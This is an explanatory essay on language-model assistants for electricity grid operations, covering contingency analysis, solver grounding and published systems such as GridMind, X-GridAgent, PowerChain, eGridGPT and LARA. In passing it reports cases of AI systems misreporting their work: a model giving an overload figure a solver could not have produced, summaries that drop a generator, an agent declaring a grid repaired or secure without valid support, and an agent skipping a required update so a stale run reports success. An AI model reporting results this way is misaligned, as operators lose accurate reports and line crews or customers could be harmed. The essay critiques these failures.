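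The flows on the two parallel lines can be calculated by hand. If each line has a reactance of 0.1 per unit (a fraction of a reference value, here based on 100 MVA) and no resistance, and equipment at both ends holds the voltage at its normal level, the phase angles at the two ends must differ by 3.4 degrees for each line to carry 60 MW. If line A trips, line B needs a difference of 6.9 degrees to carry all 120 MW. The active power on line B is the sum of the two earlier flows, but the total reactive power absorbed by the lines rises from about 7 to about 14 Mvar. If nothing supplies the extra 7 Mvar, the city's voltage falls. A grid with 2,000 nodes has several thousand unknowns such as these angles, and a change in one affects all the others.

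A language model that predicts a number as text doesn't compute a mismatch, so nothing in the process shows whether the voltages it writes satisfy the equations. Current models are good at writing programs that solve the equations, but the figure then comes from a solver.

Some researchers have language models predict the results anyway. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) lists one such system, PowerGraph-LLM, which predicts optimal power flow (the cheapest dispatch that respects every limit) without a solver or an explicit check. Wen and Chen object in *X-GridAgent* (2025) that decisions made this way are not grounded in physical laws and cannot guarantee trustworthy results. Their objection seems right for a control room, at least when no solver checks the predictions.

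### One question, from request to answer

Suppose an operator asks, "What happens if line A trips?" Both lines carry 60 MW and have a rating of 100 MW.

The model has to identify the equipment and time the operator means. Control rooms and planning departments often use different names for the same line, and two substations may each have a "line A". The operator has not mentioned an hour and most likely means now, but an operator preparing for the evening peak may mean six o'clock, when the transfer is larger. If the assistant picks the wrong hour, its calculations may be correct but they will describe the wrong grid conditions, so it should at least state the hour it assumed.

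The assistant then chooses a tool, and the right one here is contingency analysis. An ordinary power flow on the present grid would correctly return 60 MW on each line, but it wouldn't show what happens if line A is lost. Optimal power flow would be a more dangerous choice. With line A removed, it would reduce the cheap generation until line B carried exactly 100 MW and then report no overload, because its result would describe the grid after the operator had fixed the problem.

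Next the model fills in the tool's arguments. In X-GridAgent, a contingency request consists mainly of a line's number in the network model. Some software counts from zero, so the seventh line is number 6, and an off-by-one error produces a normal-looking result for the wrong line. With two identical lines, the error would be hard to spot, because losing B puts the same 120 MW on A as losing A puts on B.

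Software can check the arguments before the solver runs. A simple check confirms that the line exists and the hour is valid, but not that the operator meant that line. *PowerDAG* (Badmus and Pandey, 2026) adds a check on the order of the steps. Badmus and Pandey had found that an agent could skip updating the network model and call the power-flow solver directly. The solver then used the old state and reported success. Their software keeps a list of what must happen before each tool call. If something is missing, it blocks the call, leaves the stored network unchanged and sends the agent instructions on what to do first.

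The solver now calculates the flows, and its answer depends on the network model. If the model still contains a third, identical line that crews disconnected last month, the solver will split the 120 MW between line B and the disconnected line, find 60 MW on each and report that the grid is secure. A run that fails to converge gives no answer, but numbers from its last attempt or from an earlier run may still be in memory, and badly written software could pass them on as results.

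With the right grid model and a converged solution, the tool returns 120 MW on line B against a rating of 100 MW. Real results are much longer. A power flow on the synthetic Texas grid that Wen and Chen used produces a table of 3,992 lines with 14 columns, and retrieval software that splits such a table into text passages can miss the most heavily loaded lines. In their assistant, the language model selects the relevant table and columns, and ordinary code then sorts the rows by value. The model can still select the wrong column, such as flow in MW instead of percentage loading. The two figures match on a line rated at 100 MW, but a flow of 120 MW on a line rated at 400 MW is only 30% loading.

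Finally, the model writes the answer. A good answer would be "If line A trips now, line B would carry 120 MW against a rating of 100 MW, so the grid is not N-1 secure." Saying that line B "would take over the full 120 MW" gives the same figure but leaves out the rating, so the operator can't tell from the answer that the line would be overloaded. Such omissions are easy to miss. While Wen and Chen were refining their assistant's instructions, it correctly reported a voltage violation but didn't say which contingency caused it. A second language model judging the answers missed this, and a human expert had to point it out.

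An answer can go wrong at any of five steps: reading the request, choosing the tool, filling in the arguments, solving, and wording the answer. If each step is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). A task with 20 such steps would be right 67% of the time. To get all five steps right 99% of the time, each has to be right about 99.8% of the time. If checks catch half of the errors at each step, the five-step figure rises from 90% to 95%.

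Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but probably wrong. An outdated network model causes errors in every study until someone corrects it, so wrong answers would cluster. But some early mistakes make a later tool fail visibly, and the agent can then go back and correct them.

### GridMind and X-GridAgent

The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls solver-in-the-loop grounding an emerging design principle for power-system agents and names GridMind, X-GridAgent and PowerChain as examples. GridMind and X-GridAgent analyze transmission grids.

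*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, describes a system with one agent for optimal power flow and another for contingency analysis. A planner assigns requests, and a coordinator passes results between the agents. The model is instructed never to make up solver outputs. All calculations run in pandapower, an open-source solver, and each figure in a reply should match a field in the stored results. The system also logs changes so that, after a user raises the load at one node, the contingency agent can check whether its earlier results are out of date.

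The researchers tested it on standard IEEE test grids of 14 to 300 nodes. All six language models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, solved the optimal power flow for the 118-node grid. Contingency analysis had no reference answer, so the researchers compared the models with one another. Five models named the same five critical lines and a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini named a slightly different set and gave 165%. Jin and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in the models' design and training, but that doesn't explain how the overload figure changed. A solver gives the same output for the same input, so GPT-5 Mini either requested a different calculation or misreported the result. If an outage on this grid can load a line to 165%, the other five models missed it.

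The paper's transcripts show more problems of this kind. In one, GridMind reports that the optimal power flow converged, but also that generation falls 374 MW short of the 4,242 MW load. GridMind is supposed to verify that power balances to within 0.0001 per unit, which is 0.01 MW on a 100 MVA base. The solution itself was probably fine. The summary may have left out a generator, since the paper lists 54 in the test grid and the transcript counts 53. The total cost is also within 0.04% of the one X-GridAgent got from the same solver on the same grid, with slightly different voltage limits. GridMind did flag the gap and recommend checking it, but an operator reading the reply during a shift would have had to find out whether 374 MW was missing from the grid or only from the summary.

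In another transcript, GridMind runs all 186 single outages of the 118-node grid and reports no overloads, which contradicts the 137% that five models gave. The highest loading it mentions is about 4.5%. Loadings this low suggest that the file contains placeholder ratings, set so high that no line can exceed them. If so, the result has no practical meaning, even though it came from a solver and therefore meets the definition of grounding.

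X-GridAgent, from Texas A&M University, breaks a request into tasks and sends each to one of eight tool servers, including those for power flow, contingencies, short circuits and document retrieval. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. After each tool call, the language model judges whether the task is complete. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, which presents a rival system, calls this kind of verification only "implicit".

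Wen and Chen ran 11 queries 30 times each with GPT-5, on IEEE grids and the synthetic Texas grid, and report that every answer was correct. Some queries took up to six tasks. In one, they requested the cost of running a 39-node grid normally, with a line out of service, and with all loads doubled. The case with doubled loads did not converge, and the assistant reported this and gave no cost, which is how an assistant should handle a failed solution.

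The 330 correct runs are weaker evidence of the assistant's ability than they look, because they repeat only 11 different questions. The repetition shows that the assistant is consistent, not that it can answer other questions. The 11 questions are not a random sample of what users ask, and even if they were, a perfect score would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with failure on almost one in four new questions.

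Both assistants also studied the loss of line 6 in the 118-node grid and found that the voltage at node 37 falls to 0.939 of its normal value. X-GridAgent reported one violation because it used a minimum of 0.94, while GridMind used 0.95 and listed four nodes below it. An operator who asks how many violations an outage would cause therefore needs to see the limits along with the count.

### PowerChain and real data from Vermont

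Badmus, Sang and colleagues (2025), mainly at the University of Vermont, built *PowerChain* for distribution grids. They connected it to network models and customer meter readings from Vermont Electric Cooperative, a local grid company. One of the harder tasks was to calculate how much solar output the Rochester feeder (the network that one substation circuit supplies) could accept at 3 p.m. on 19 March 2025, with voltages within 5% of normal and transformers at no more than 110% of their rating.

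Three experts prepared reference solutions for 40 tasks. The researchers gave PowerChain ten of these as worked examples and tested it on the other 30. They tried eight language models with different amounts of information and ran every task five times. A run counted as a success if its numerical result matched the experts'. GPT-5 had the highest overall success rate:

| Information given to GPT-5 | Simple tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
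|---|---|---|---|
| Names and arguments of the tools | 84% | 20% | 10% |
| The same, with descriptions of each tool | 100% | 82% | 62% |
| Descriptions and passages retrieved from research papers | 100% | 72% | 40% |
| Descriptions and ten worked examples | 100% | 98% | 80% |

Success falls as tasks need longer chains of tool calls, as expected when every step must succeed. Retrieved papers made GPT-5 worse on medium and hard tasks. The papers covered the right methods, but research papers explain why a calculation works and rarely list which function to call first. The worked examples did show this, but they did little for the two small open models, which solved none of the hard tasks even with all ten examples.

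PowerChain also has a verifier, which runs the chain of tool calls and accepts it if no tool reports an error. That would catch a misspelled feeder but not a study of the wrong hour. Its successor, PowerDAG, catches some of the errors the verifier misses with its checks on the order of steps. Badmus and Pandey report that PowerDAG succeeded on 98.0% of 150 new queries with GPT-5.5 and 92.7% with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. Some queries still fail, so an engineer would have to keep checking the results, though far less often than with PowerChain.

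Other developers have adopted the same division of labour. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026) connects agents to PSS/E, a commercial program from Siemens. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) discusses what a transmission grid company would require of such agents, including human supervision. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) reports that a commercial product was both the most accurate and the fastest system on 519 tasks, but the product's makers wrote the paper and ran the comparison themselves. All three papers cover studies done by engineers, who usually have hours to notice a mistake, while an operator may have minutes.

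### eGridGPT and its digital-twin check

*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an eleven-step workflow for a control-room assistant designed at the laboratory formerly called NREL. The operator asks a question while measurements, state estimates and contingency results stream in. The language model drafts suggestions, and a digital twin simulates them before the operator sees any, passing on only the workable ones. The operator can then add complications, such as a failed communication link, and the twin runs the simulations again. A further filter removes suggestions that could cause serious disruption, and the operator chooses from what remains. The designers leave the final decision to a person because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions.

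If line A tripped and the model suggested opening line B to relieve its overload, the twin would show the city without power and reject the suggestion. It would accept a 20 MW redispatch. (Finding a good remedy is much harder on a real grid, where many are possible.) But if the twin still included the third line, which crews had disconnected, it would show no overload and might accept leaving the transfer at 120 MW. The last filter, which rejects large disruptions, could also remove the right option before the operator sees it, because sometimes operators need to disconnect some customers deliberately to save the rest of the grid.

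Choi and colleagues did not test this workflow. The one result they report is for matching equipment names, which often differ between a control room's live model and the planning model. Staff take several weeks to match them by hand. Mistral 7B, a small open language model, did it within a minute. The researchers then used the matches to set up the planning model for a past event, and its simulated frequency and power flow on a major transmission path came close to those from the control room's model. They do not say what share of the names Mistral 7B matched correctly, and a close fit on one path could hide wrong matches elsewhere. Kroposki's later slides, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, still list fully automated operation of eGridGPT with a digital twin as the "next step".

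eGridGPT uses only open models that a grid company can run on its own computers. According to Kroposki, NERC's security rules for critical infrastructure do not currently allow cloud services. That makes the best published scores less relevant to American control rooms, since GridMind, X-GridAgent and PowerChain all got theirs from commercial models that they reached over the internet. PowerDAG's 92.7% with an open model is a better guide, although it comes from distribution studies.

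| Assistant | Grid data in the tests | Real operating data? |
|---|---|---|
| GridMind | IEEE test grids | No |
| X-GridAgent | IEEE test grids and a synthetic Texas grid | No |
| PowerChain | Feeders and meter readings from Vermont | Yes, from past dates |
| eGridGPT | Equipment names and one event from a control-room model | Only for matching names |

None of the four publications reports a trial with operators on shift.

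### Retrieving procedures, including old ones

Operators also need figures that no solver can calculate, such as how long a line may stay overloaded. These figures are in written procedures. NERC's standards alone filled 1,926 pages in 2023, and regional and company rules bring the total to several thousand, according to Choi and colleagues.

Retrieval software cuts these documents into passages and scores each one against the question. One method turns the question and the passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar the lists are. It can find a rule about "loss of a circuit" when the operator asked about a line trip. Another method counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, which works better for equipment names and section numbers. X-GridAgent combines the two when it searches grid data:

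score = λ · (word match) + (1 − λ) · (similarity of meaning)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Asked how long a certain type of under-frequency relay in Texas may wait before acting, X-GridAgent answered 20 cycles, a third of a second, and cited the exact paragraph of ERCOT's operating guide.

Neither score depends on whether a rule is still in force. Suppose an old procedure lets line B run at 120% of its rating for 15 minutes after a trip. Engineers later find that the line sags too close to a road, and a new version cuts the limit to five minutes. Redispatch takes ten minutes, so the operator could wait for line A to trip under the old rule but has to reduce the transfer beforehand under the new one. The two versions differ by a single number, so they score almost the same, and the old one may well rank first. The assistant would then report that line B would carry 120 MW, that the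 procedure allows this for 15 minutes, and that no action is necessary now. The 120 comes from a solver and the 15 from a named document. An operator who checked the cited passage would find it quoted correctly and would leave the grid insecure.

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* that a retrieved standard may also be for the wrong region or voltage level. A grid company can prevent much of this by labelling every document with its dates of validity, region and equipment, and excluding documents that don't apply before the search begins. The dates have to cover the hour being studied, since a question about tomorrow may fall under a rule that takes effect at midnight. The answer should also show the effective date next to the citation, so that the operator may notice if a standard is out of date.

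A company could instead train the language model on its procedures, and eGridGPT's design includes both training and retrieval. Training may teach a model control-room vocabulary, but it is a poor way to store rules that change, because a company can't easily remove a withdrawn rule from a trained model, while deleting a document from a search index takes seconds. Operators also can't open a source passage for an answer that comes from the model's training.

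### Grid foundation models

A separate line of research develops grid foundation models, such as GridFM, which are large neural networks that learn from voltages, power flows and network layouts instead of text. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* describes the aim as training one model on many different grids so that it can help with power flow and other tasks. In one common training method, developers hide some of a grid's values and train the model to fill them in.

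Such a model cannot read an operator's question or a switching procedure. An assistant could call it in place of a solver, but the flows would still be predictions and would not be guaranteed to satisfy the power-flow equations. They are easier to check than a language model's text. Software can put the predicted voltages and angles into the equations once and calculate the mismatch at every node, which takes far less computation than solving the equations. If the mismatch is small, the prediction is as good as a converged solution for that network model. If it is large, the assistant can use a conventional solver instead. The assistant could also screen thousands of contingencies with the fast model and send only the doubtful ones to the solver, but if the model wrongly passed a dangerous contingency, the solver would never check it.

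Estimates that fill in for missing measurements are harder to verify. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) suggests that generative AI could improve state estimation where there are no measurements. That could help with the small solar units that Spanish operators could not see before the blackout. But if an assistant later reports one of these estimates as the voltage at a substation, the operator may assume that an instrument measured it. An estimated value therefore needs a label that stays with it through to the assistant's answer.

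## Proposing actions: dispatch, switching and restoration

Once an assistant has correctly reported that losing line A would overload line B, the operator has to decide what to do. An action is feasible if the equipment can carry it out and the grid then stays within its limits with everything else still in service. It is secure if it also leaves the grid N-1 secure. It is cheapest if no other action that meets the same requirements costs less.

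A fluent proposal may be none of these. Suppose an assistant makes the prudent-sounding recommendation to take line A out of service in a controlled way, so that it cannot trip unexpectedly, and to raise output near the city by 15 MW to compensate. Line B would then carry 105 MW, above its 100 MW rating, and if it tripped, the city would lose most of its supply.

### What the redispatch costs

The remedy for the two lines was a 20 MW redispatch. Suppose power costs $25 per megawatt-hour in the cheap region and $55 from a generator near the city. Each megawatt moved adds $30 an hour, so the redispatch costs 20 × $30 = $600 an hour.

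| Proposal | Extra cost per hour | Flow on each line | Flow on B if A trips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $0 | 60 MW | 120 MW | Feasible, not secure |
| Move 10 MW | $300 | 55 MW | 110 MW | Feasible, not secure |
| Move 20 MW | $600 | 50 MW | 100 MW | Cheapest secure action |
| Move 30 MW | $900 | 45 MW | 90 MW | Secure, but not cheapest |

An ordinary optimal power flow models only the grid as it stands, so it would return "no change" at $0. A security-constrained version adds the limits that must hold after each contingency, so it would return the $600 answer. The bad advice about line A costs 15 × 30 = $450 an hour, so an assistant that ranked proposals by cost without checking them would place it above the right one.

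### Testing the proposal against the next contingency

To test the 20 MW redispatch, the assistant applies it to the digital twin and runs a contingency analysis. If either line trips, the other carries 100 MW, exactly its rating. The city generator, idle until now, could also trip. If it does and the cheap region makes up the 20 MW, the lines go back to carrying 60 MW each. That is within limits but no longer secure, so the operator would need another remedy straight away.

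The result leaves the lines no spare capacity, and the quick formula for flows leaves out reactive power, which usually counts toward a line's rating. With the reactance used earlier, a line that carries 100 MW also takes in about 5 Mvar at each end, so the full AC calculation gives 100.1 MVA, slightly above the rating. An operator would probably move another megawatt or two, at $30 an hour per megawatt.

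The test also has to be repeated after anything trips. If line A actually fails, the earlier finding that the grid was secure no longer applies, because line B is the only connection left and losing it would cut off 100 of the city's 120 MW.

The value of such a test depends on what it covers. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* describes GridDebugAgent, which changes generator settings, switches lines or disconnects customers, then reruns the power flow and repeats until no violations remain. In one example, it finds excessive voltage at two nodes, lowers the output settings of generators and reports that the network is repaired. A power flow without violations shows that the repaired grid is feasible, but the two lines at 60 MW each would pass the same check.

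*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false-safe" for a claim that an unsafe grid is secure when no valid calculation supports it. In this benchmark, an agent must find the most dangerous double outages on a 39-node grid. The grid has 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 possible double outages, but the agent may run exact calculations for only 80 and report only 20. A hidden program calculates all 1,035 and gives credit for a dangerous case only if the agent both tested and reported it, which stops an agent from scoring well by guessing.

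The resulting false-safe rate can rank agents, but it doesn't measure how often one would tell an operator that a dangerous grid is safe. The benchmark counts 52 cases as dangerous, so even a perfect agent with room for 20 would miss 32 of them and get a rate of 62%. The benchmark also uses the quick formula, so it cannot detect voltage problems.

### Generation: dispatch and reserves

Dispatch software uses the cheapest generators first, departing from that order where the network requires it. It also has to keep some generators running below their maximum as reserve, so that they can make up for a sudden loss.

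The 20 MW redispatch could break a reserve rule while fixing the line problem. Suppose the city generator can produce 30 MW and the grid company requires 20 MW of reserve on the city's side of the lines. The redispatch cuts the generator's spare capacity from 30 MW to 10 MW. The cheap generators gain 20 MW of spare capacity, but using it to supply the city would push the two lines above their secure limit again. An assistant that adds up reserve across the whole grid would find no change and miss the 10 MW shortfall on the city's side.

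In *GAIA*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to teach dispatch to a language model directly. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, by continuing its training on 160,000 specialised examples. About 85% of the examples came from simulations of grids with 14 to 118 nodes, and the rest from textbooks, papers and regulations. The simulations covered adjusting generators after the busiest lines lose capacity, judging whether it is safe to disconnect a heavily loaded line, and choosing the order in which to restart generators after a total blackout (a "black start"), but not setting reserves.

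The training answers for disconnecting a line are flawed because Cheng and colleagues labelled a disconnection safe if an optimal power flow converged afterwards. The solver removes any overload by redispatch before it returns a result, so opening line A in the two-line example would count as safe. GAIA therefore learned to predict whether a remedy exists, rather than whether the grid can withstand the switching without redispatch.

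The researchers tested GAIA on ElecBench, a set of questions about power systems for which GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own. These are some of the dispatch scores, rounded:

| Model | Factual accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| GAIA, 70 billion parameters | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 4.6 | 9.7 |

GAIA had the highest safety score, which Cheng and colleagues emphasise, but the smallest Llama 2 came close to it with the least accurate answers in the comparison. The safety score evidently measures something other than correct dispatch, perhaps cautious wording. GAIA was less accurate than GPT-3.5, a general model with no training in dispatch. Fine-tuning helped much more with black starts, where accuracy rose from 6.1 to 8.3, close to GPT-4's 8.4.

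The tables appear to contain at least one error. On general knowledge, the two smaller GAIA models have identical scores in all four categories, and three of those four scores also match the largest model's dispatch scores to the third decimal. Cheng and colleagues do not report how much GAIA's dispatches would cost compared with a solver's, which is what a grid company would want to know first. All the models are now old.

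Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, give the language model a smaller role. Reinforcement learning does the dispatching. In this method, a neural network tries out many dispatches in a simulator, gets a score for each, and gradually shifts towards those that score well. Part of the score comes from equations for cost and violated limits. The rest comes from a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which judges a sample of the dispatches against operating rules that depend on context and are hard to write as equations:

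training score = β · (score from the equations) + α · (score from the language model)

where β and α set the weight of each part.

An expert corrects the language model's scores during training. The software requests a review when violations are severe or repeated, when scores stay low, or when a score does not match what happened in the simulator. The expert can overrule the score or rewrite the scoring rules. In one kind of error, the language model underestimated how serious a set of violations was, and the neural network would have kept learning from that mistake. After training, the network dispatches without the language model or the expert. "Human-in-the-loop" in the title therefore refers to the expert's role in training, not to an operator approving each dispatch.

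| Training method | Limits violated, 30 nodes | Cost, 30 nodes | Limits violated, 118 nodes | Cost, 118 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations only | 7.4% | 577 | 9.6% | 212,000 |
| With language model | 4.3% | 555 | 9.3% | 142,000 |
| With language model and expert | 2.5% | 613 | 8.3% | 178,000 |

On the small grid, the expert's corrections removed about 40% of the remaining violations and raised the cost by 10%. On the larger grid, they raised the cost by 25% and reduced violations by one percentage point, which is no more than the variation between tests. Tu and colleagues call the economic sacrifice limited, which is fair only for the small grid.

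None of these methods is ready to dispatch a real grid. The 118-node system has roughly 400 limits to check, so a violation rate of 8.3% means more than 30 violations in an average hour. A conventional optimal power flow that converges satisfies all the limits by construction, but the tables leave out its cost. The limits also apply only to the intact grid, so the results don't cover N-1 security.

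### Transmission: choosing lines to switch

Opening a line can relieve an overload and costs almost nothing, whereas redispatch costs money every hour. Switching can help because power divides between parallel lines according to their impedance, regardless of their ratings. Suppose two parallel lines share 120 MW. The short line is rated at 50 MW and the long one at 150 MW. The short line has half the reactance of the long one, so it carries 80 MW and is overloaded. If the operator opens it, the long line carries all 120 MW, which is within its rating, but the supply then depends on that line alone.

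Operators face many such choices during a Public Safety Power Shutoff, the US term for when a company shuts lines off in dry, windy weather to keep them from starting a wildfire. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) trained a language model to propose up to three further lines to open after a shutoff. The aim is to reduce load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers, and to keep generation costs low.

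The researchers built 200 shutoff scenarios on the IEEE 118-node grid, which has 186 lines and transformers, and used a solver to find the best lines to open in each, using the quick formula without voltages. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, on some of these solutions and kept the rest for testing. To teach the model about voltage, they then drew several plans from it for each scenario, ran a full AC power flow on each plan, and formed 440 pairs, each containing a plan with better voltages and one with worse. They trained the model to favour the better plan in each pair, a method called direct preference optimisation.

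With plans from the original model, the AC power flow failed to converge in half of the scenarios. Fine-tuning reduced this to single digits and lowered the combined cost of generation and load shedding. These are large improvements over a model with no training for the task. Chehade and Zhu also included a harder comparison, with a simple neural network that had one hidden layer and was trained on the same solutions. This network had the lowest failure rate and a low typical cost, but it produced more very expensive plans. The language model with preference training had the best median voltages in the scenarios where the power flow converged for all the trained models.

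Chehade and Zhu omit two figures that an operator would want. They add the penalty for load shedding to the cost of generation and report only the total, so readers cannot tell how much demand the plans would have kept supplied. They also do not report what share of plans were invalid. Their software rejects a plan that is malformed, opens an unavailable line or opens more than three lines, and it proposes doing nothing if no valid plan remains.

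A more basic weakness is that the model's input lists which lines are out and which it may open, but leaves out demand, generator output and line ratings. If the same lines were out on a mild morning and a hot evening, the model would receive identical descriptions and could not adjust its advice to the different conditions. This input may be adequate on a test grid where little changes apart from which lines are out.

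The study also has no N-1 test, although a grid that has lost several lines to a shutoff has less margin than usual. *Optimal Load Shedding for Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2023) had already demonstrated a conventional optimisation under an N-1 contingency. Speed is a better argument for learned methods. *Machine Learning Guided Optimal Transmission Switching to Mitigate Wildfire Ignition Risk* (2025) deals with the earlier decision of which lines to shut off. It finds that optimisation scales very poorly as the network and the number of time periods grow, and uses machine learning to reach switching decisions faster.

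A shutoff plan is a single decision, but operators have to manage the consequences of one action while choosing the next. The Learn to Run a Power Network competitions test agents on such sequences of decisions in Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission company RTE. According to *RL2Grid* (2025), the simulator includes thermal limits on lines, limits on how quickly generators can change output, and a waiting period before a disconnected line can return to service.

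In an MIT master's thesis, *Toward An Explainable Electric Power Grid Operation Assistant Using Large Language Models*, Ravichandran (2025) ran several language-model agents on this benchmark, some with tools and some without. They did better in scenarios that required exploring different actions and struggled in steady operation, where an assistant for operators would spend most of its time. One possible reason is that a steady grid often needs no action, but an agent asked for an action at every step tends to propose one. Limited computing power restricted the choice of model and the length of the scenarios, and the agents did not work smoothly with the simulator. The thesis dates from February 2025, so newer models might well do better.

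### Distribution: reconfiguring a network

Most distribution networks are radial, meaning that power reaches each customer by one path. Neighbouring feeders meet at tie switches, which operators normally leave open. Operators can close one switch and open another to move customers from one feeder to its neighbour, which can reduce losses or restore power after a fault. A valid arrangement has no loops and leaves no customer disconnected, so the number of closed lines is always one less than the number of nodes (32 in a 33-node network).

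*LLM4DistReconfig* (Christou, Islam and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama models to choose which lines should be open to minimise losses. An optimisation program supplied the correct answers for thousands of demand patterns on standard test networks. Training penalised loops, disconnected sections and opening lines that the optimiser kept closed.

These measures greatly reduced the number of improper answers, which were in the wrong format or broke the rules. With an early set of instructions, fine-tuned Llama 2 answered 481 of 500 test questions improperly. Better instructions brought this down to 331, the penalties to 208, and longer training to 24, or about 5%. Longer training had mixed results on unfamiliar networks. Training a newer Llama model for 30 rounds instead of 20 halved its improper answers on a network of 136 nodes but produced many more on one of 37 nodes.

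Ordinary software can catch nearly all improper answers by counting the closed lines and tracing the path to each node. A valid answer with higher losses than necessary is harder to detect, because that requires the optimisation the model was supposed to replace. The model also writes the resulting voltages and losses as text. Christou and colleagues found these very close to the true values, but the figures shown to operators should still come from a solver. The test networks were balanced, with equal demand on all three phases. Christou and colleagues acknowledge that real feeders are unbalanced, which happens because most houses connect to a single phase.

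### Restoring service after a storm

After a storm, operators must decide where to send repair crews and mobile generators and which switches to close. In *LARA* (Warrier, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one program lists the possible assignments for each crew and generator, with travel times and expected benefits, and a language model chooses from the list. A simple algorithm repeatedly closes the switch that restores the most demand, weighted by priority, until no switch helps. The system simulates up to five candidate plans and keeps the best.

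The score below is the power restored over time, weighted by priority, relative to what a solver achieved with up to an hour for each decision. Each step lasts five minutes.

| Method | Score, 13 nodes | Steps to finish, 13 nodes | Score, 33 nodes | Steps to finish, 33 nodes | Time per decision, 33 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 100% | 4.4 | 100% | 14.6 | 59 minutes |
| LARA | 96% | 8.3 | 113% | 12.1 | 18 seconds |
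| Reinforcement learning | 94% | 6.5 | 75% | 22.5 | 0.5 seconds |
| Nearest-first rule | 58% | 12.9 | 15% | 29.6 | Under 1 second |

LARA could score 113% because the solver ran out of time in nine of the ten 33-node scenarios and returned the best plan it had found so far, which may not have been the best possible. LARA still has a real advantage there, because an operator who needs a decision within five minutes cannot wait an hour. On the smaller network, the solver found the best plan in five seconds, as fast as LARA, and its plan reconnected everyone after about 22 minutes, compared with 41 for LARA's. LARA's score also depends on the language model. The main results used Llama 3.3, and the 33-node score fell to 97% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

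Warrier and colleagues report that LARA violated no constraints, but their model leaves out voltage limits and the thermal limits of lines. A plan could therefore restore power to a neighbourhood through a line that cannot safely carry the load.

*An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) describes a system that does check these limits. Software first lists the possible actions, such as reconnecting a load, closing a tie switch, repairing a line or starting a local generator. Language-model agents arrange these into plans, and an AC power flow calculation tests every plan in a copy of the network. The system carries out only the first step of the chosen plan, then starts again from the new state. Chowdhury and Li report better restoration than with reinforcement learning, a search method or a single language-model agent.

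Their framework has a weak point before the language model is involved. A formula ranks the possible actions and passes on a shortlist:

S = 0.40 · O + 0.25 · U + 0.35 · C

O is the demand restored immediately, multiplied by a priority weight. U is the additional demand that the action brings within reach, and C is 1 for a critical customer and 0 otherwise. Because O and U are amounts of power and C is a plain number, the ranking depends on the unit of power. For example, with equal priority weights and U at zero, a shopping street that uses 200 kW scores 80 in kilowatts, and a hospital that uses 100 kW scores about 40. In megawatts, the street scores 0.08 and the hospital 0.39. Using the wrong unit could move a hospital down the list, or off it, before any agent sees the options.

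### Danger to line crews

A wrong switching step can kill someone. Repair crews depend on operators to disconnect a line from every source, and they test that it is dead and connect it to earth before they touch it. Closing the wrong switch while they work could make the line live again.

Suppose a feeder has three sections in a row. The substation supplies section 1, a storm has damaged section 2, and section 3 ends at an open tie switch to a neighbouring feeder. To restore section 3, the operator opens the switches on both sides of section 2 and then closes the tie. If the assistant lists the same steps but has the operator close the tie before opening the switch between sections 2 and 3, the neighbouring feeder briefly energises section 2, which could kill a crew already working there. Both sequences leave every switch in the same position, so a power flow on the final state gives identical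 results.

Another risk is that a small generator at a house or shop can feed power backwards through the local transformer, which raises the voltage to the feeder's several thousand volts. A line disconnected from the substation may therefore still be live. Starting a local generator is one of the four actions in Chowdhury and Li's framework.

The usual restoration objective makes the problem worse, because it rewards energising as much of the network as possible as early as possible. LARA tracks the location and repair speed of each crew, but its stated constraints do not include whether a crew is working on a particular line. An assistant in a real control room would need that information from the company's record of work permits and safety tags. Software should remove every tagged switch from the list of possible actions before the list reaches the language model, and check every intermediate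 state as well as the final one. The record may be out of date, so the operator still has to confirm with the crew.

### Why not just use optimisation software?

Solvers already choose dispatches and switching plans, and the published tests give engineers good reason to prefer them. A solver or another search program supplied the training answers for GAIA, LLM4DistReconfig and the first stage of the wildfire study. A model that imitates a solver can at best produce the same answers faster. Many solvers can also calculate how far their answer could be from the best possible one, but a language model gives no comparable guarantee. None of these studies shows a language model beating a solver that had time to finish.

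Supporters of language models reply that finding the best action is only part of the job, because someone has to state the problem first. After a storm, much of the information arrives as messages about blocked roads and revised damage estimates. LARA lets operators enter such changes during a restoration and replans around them. A language model is well suited to turning these messages into constraints, but mistakes at this stage are dangerous. If it left the N-1 rule out of the two-line problem, the solver would return "no change" at $0 and correctly prove that this was the cheapest solution to the problem without that rule. The assistant should therefore show the operator its list of constraints before the solver runs.

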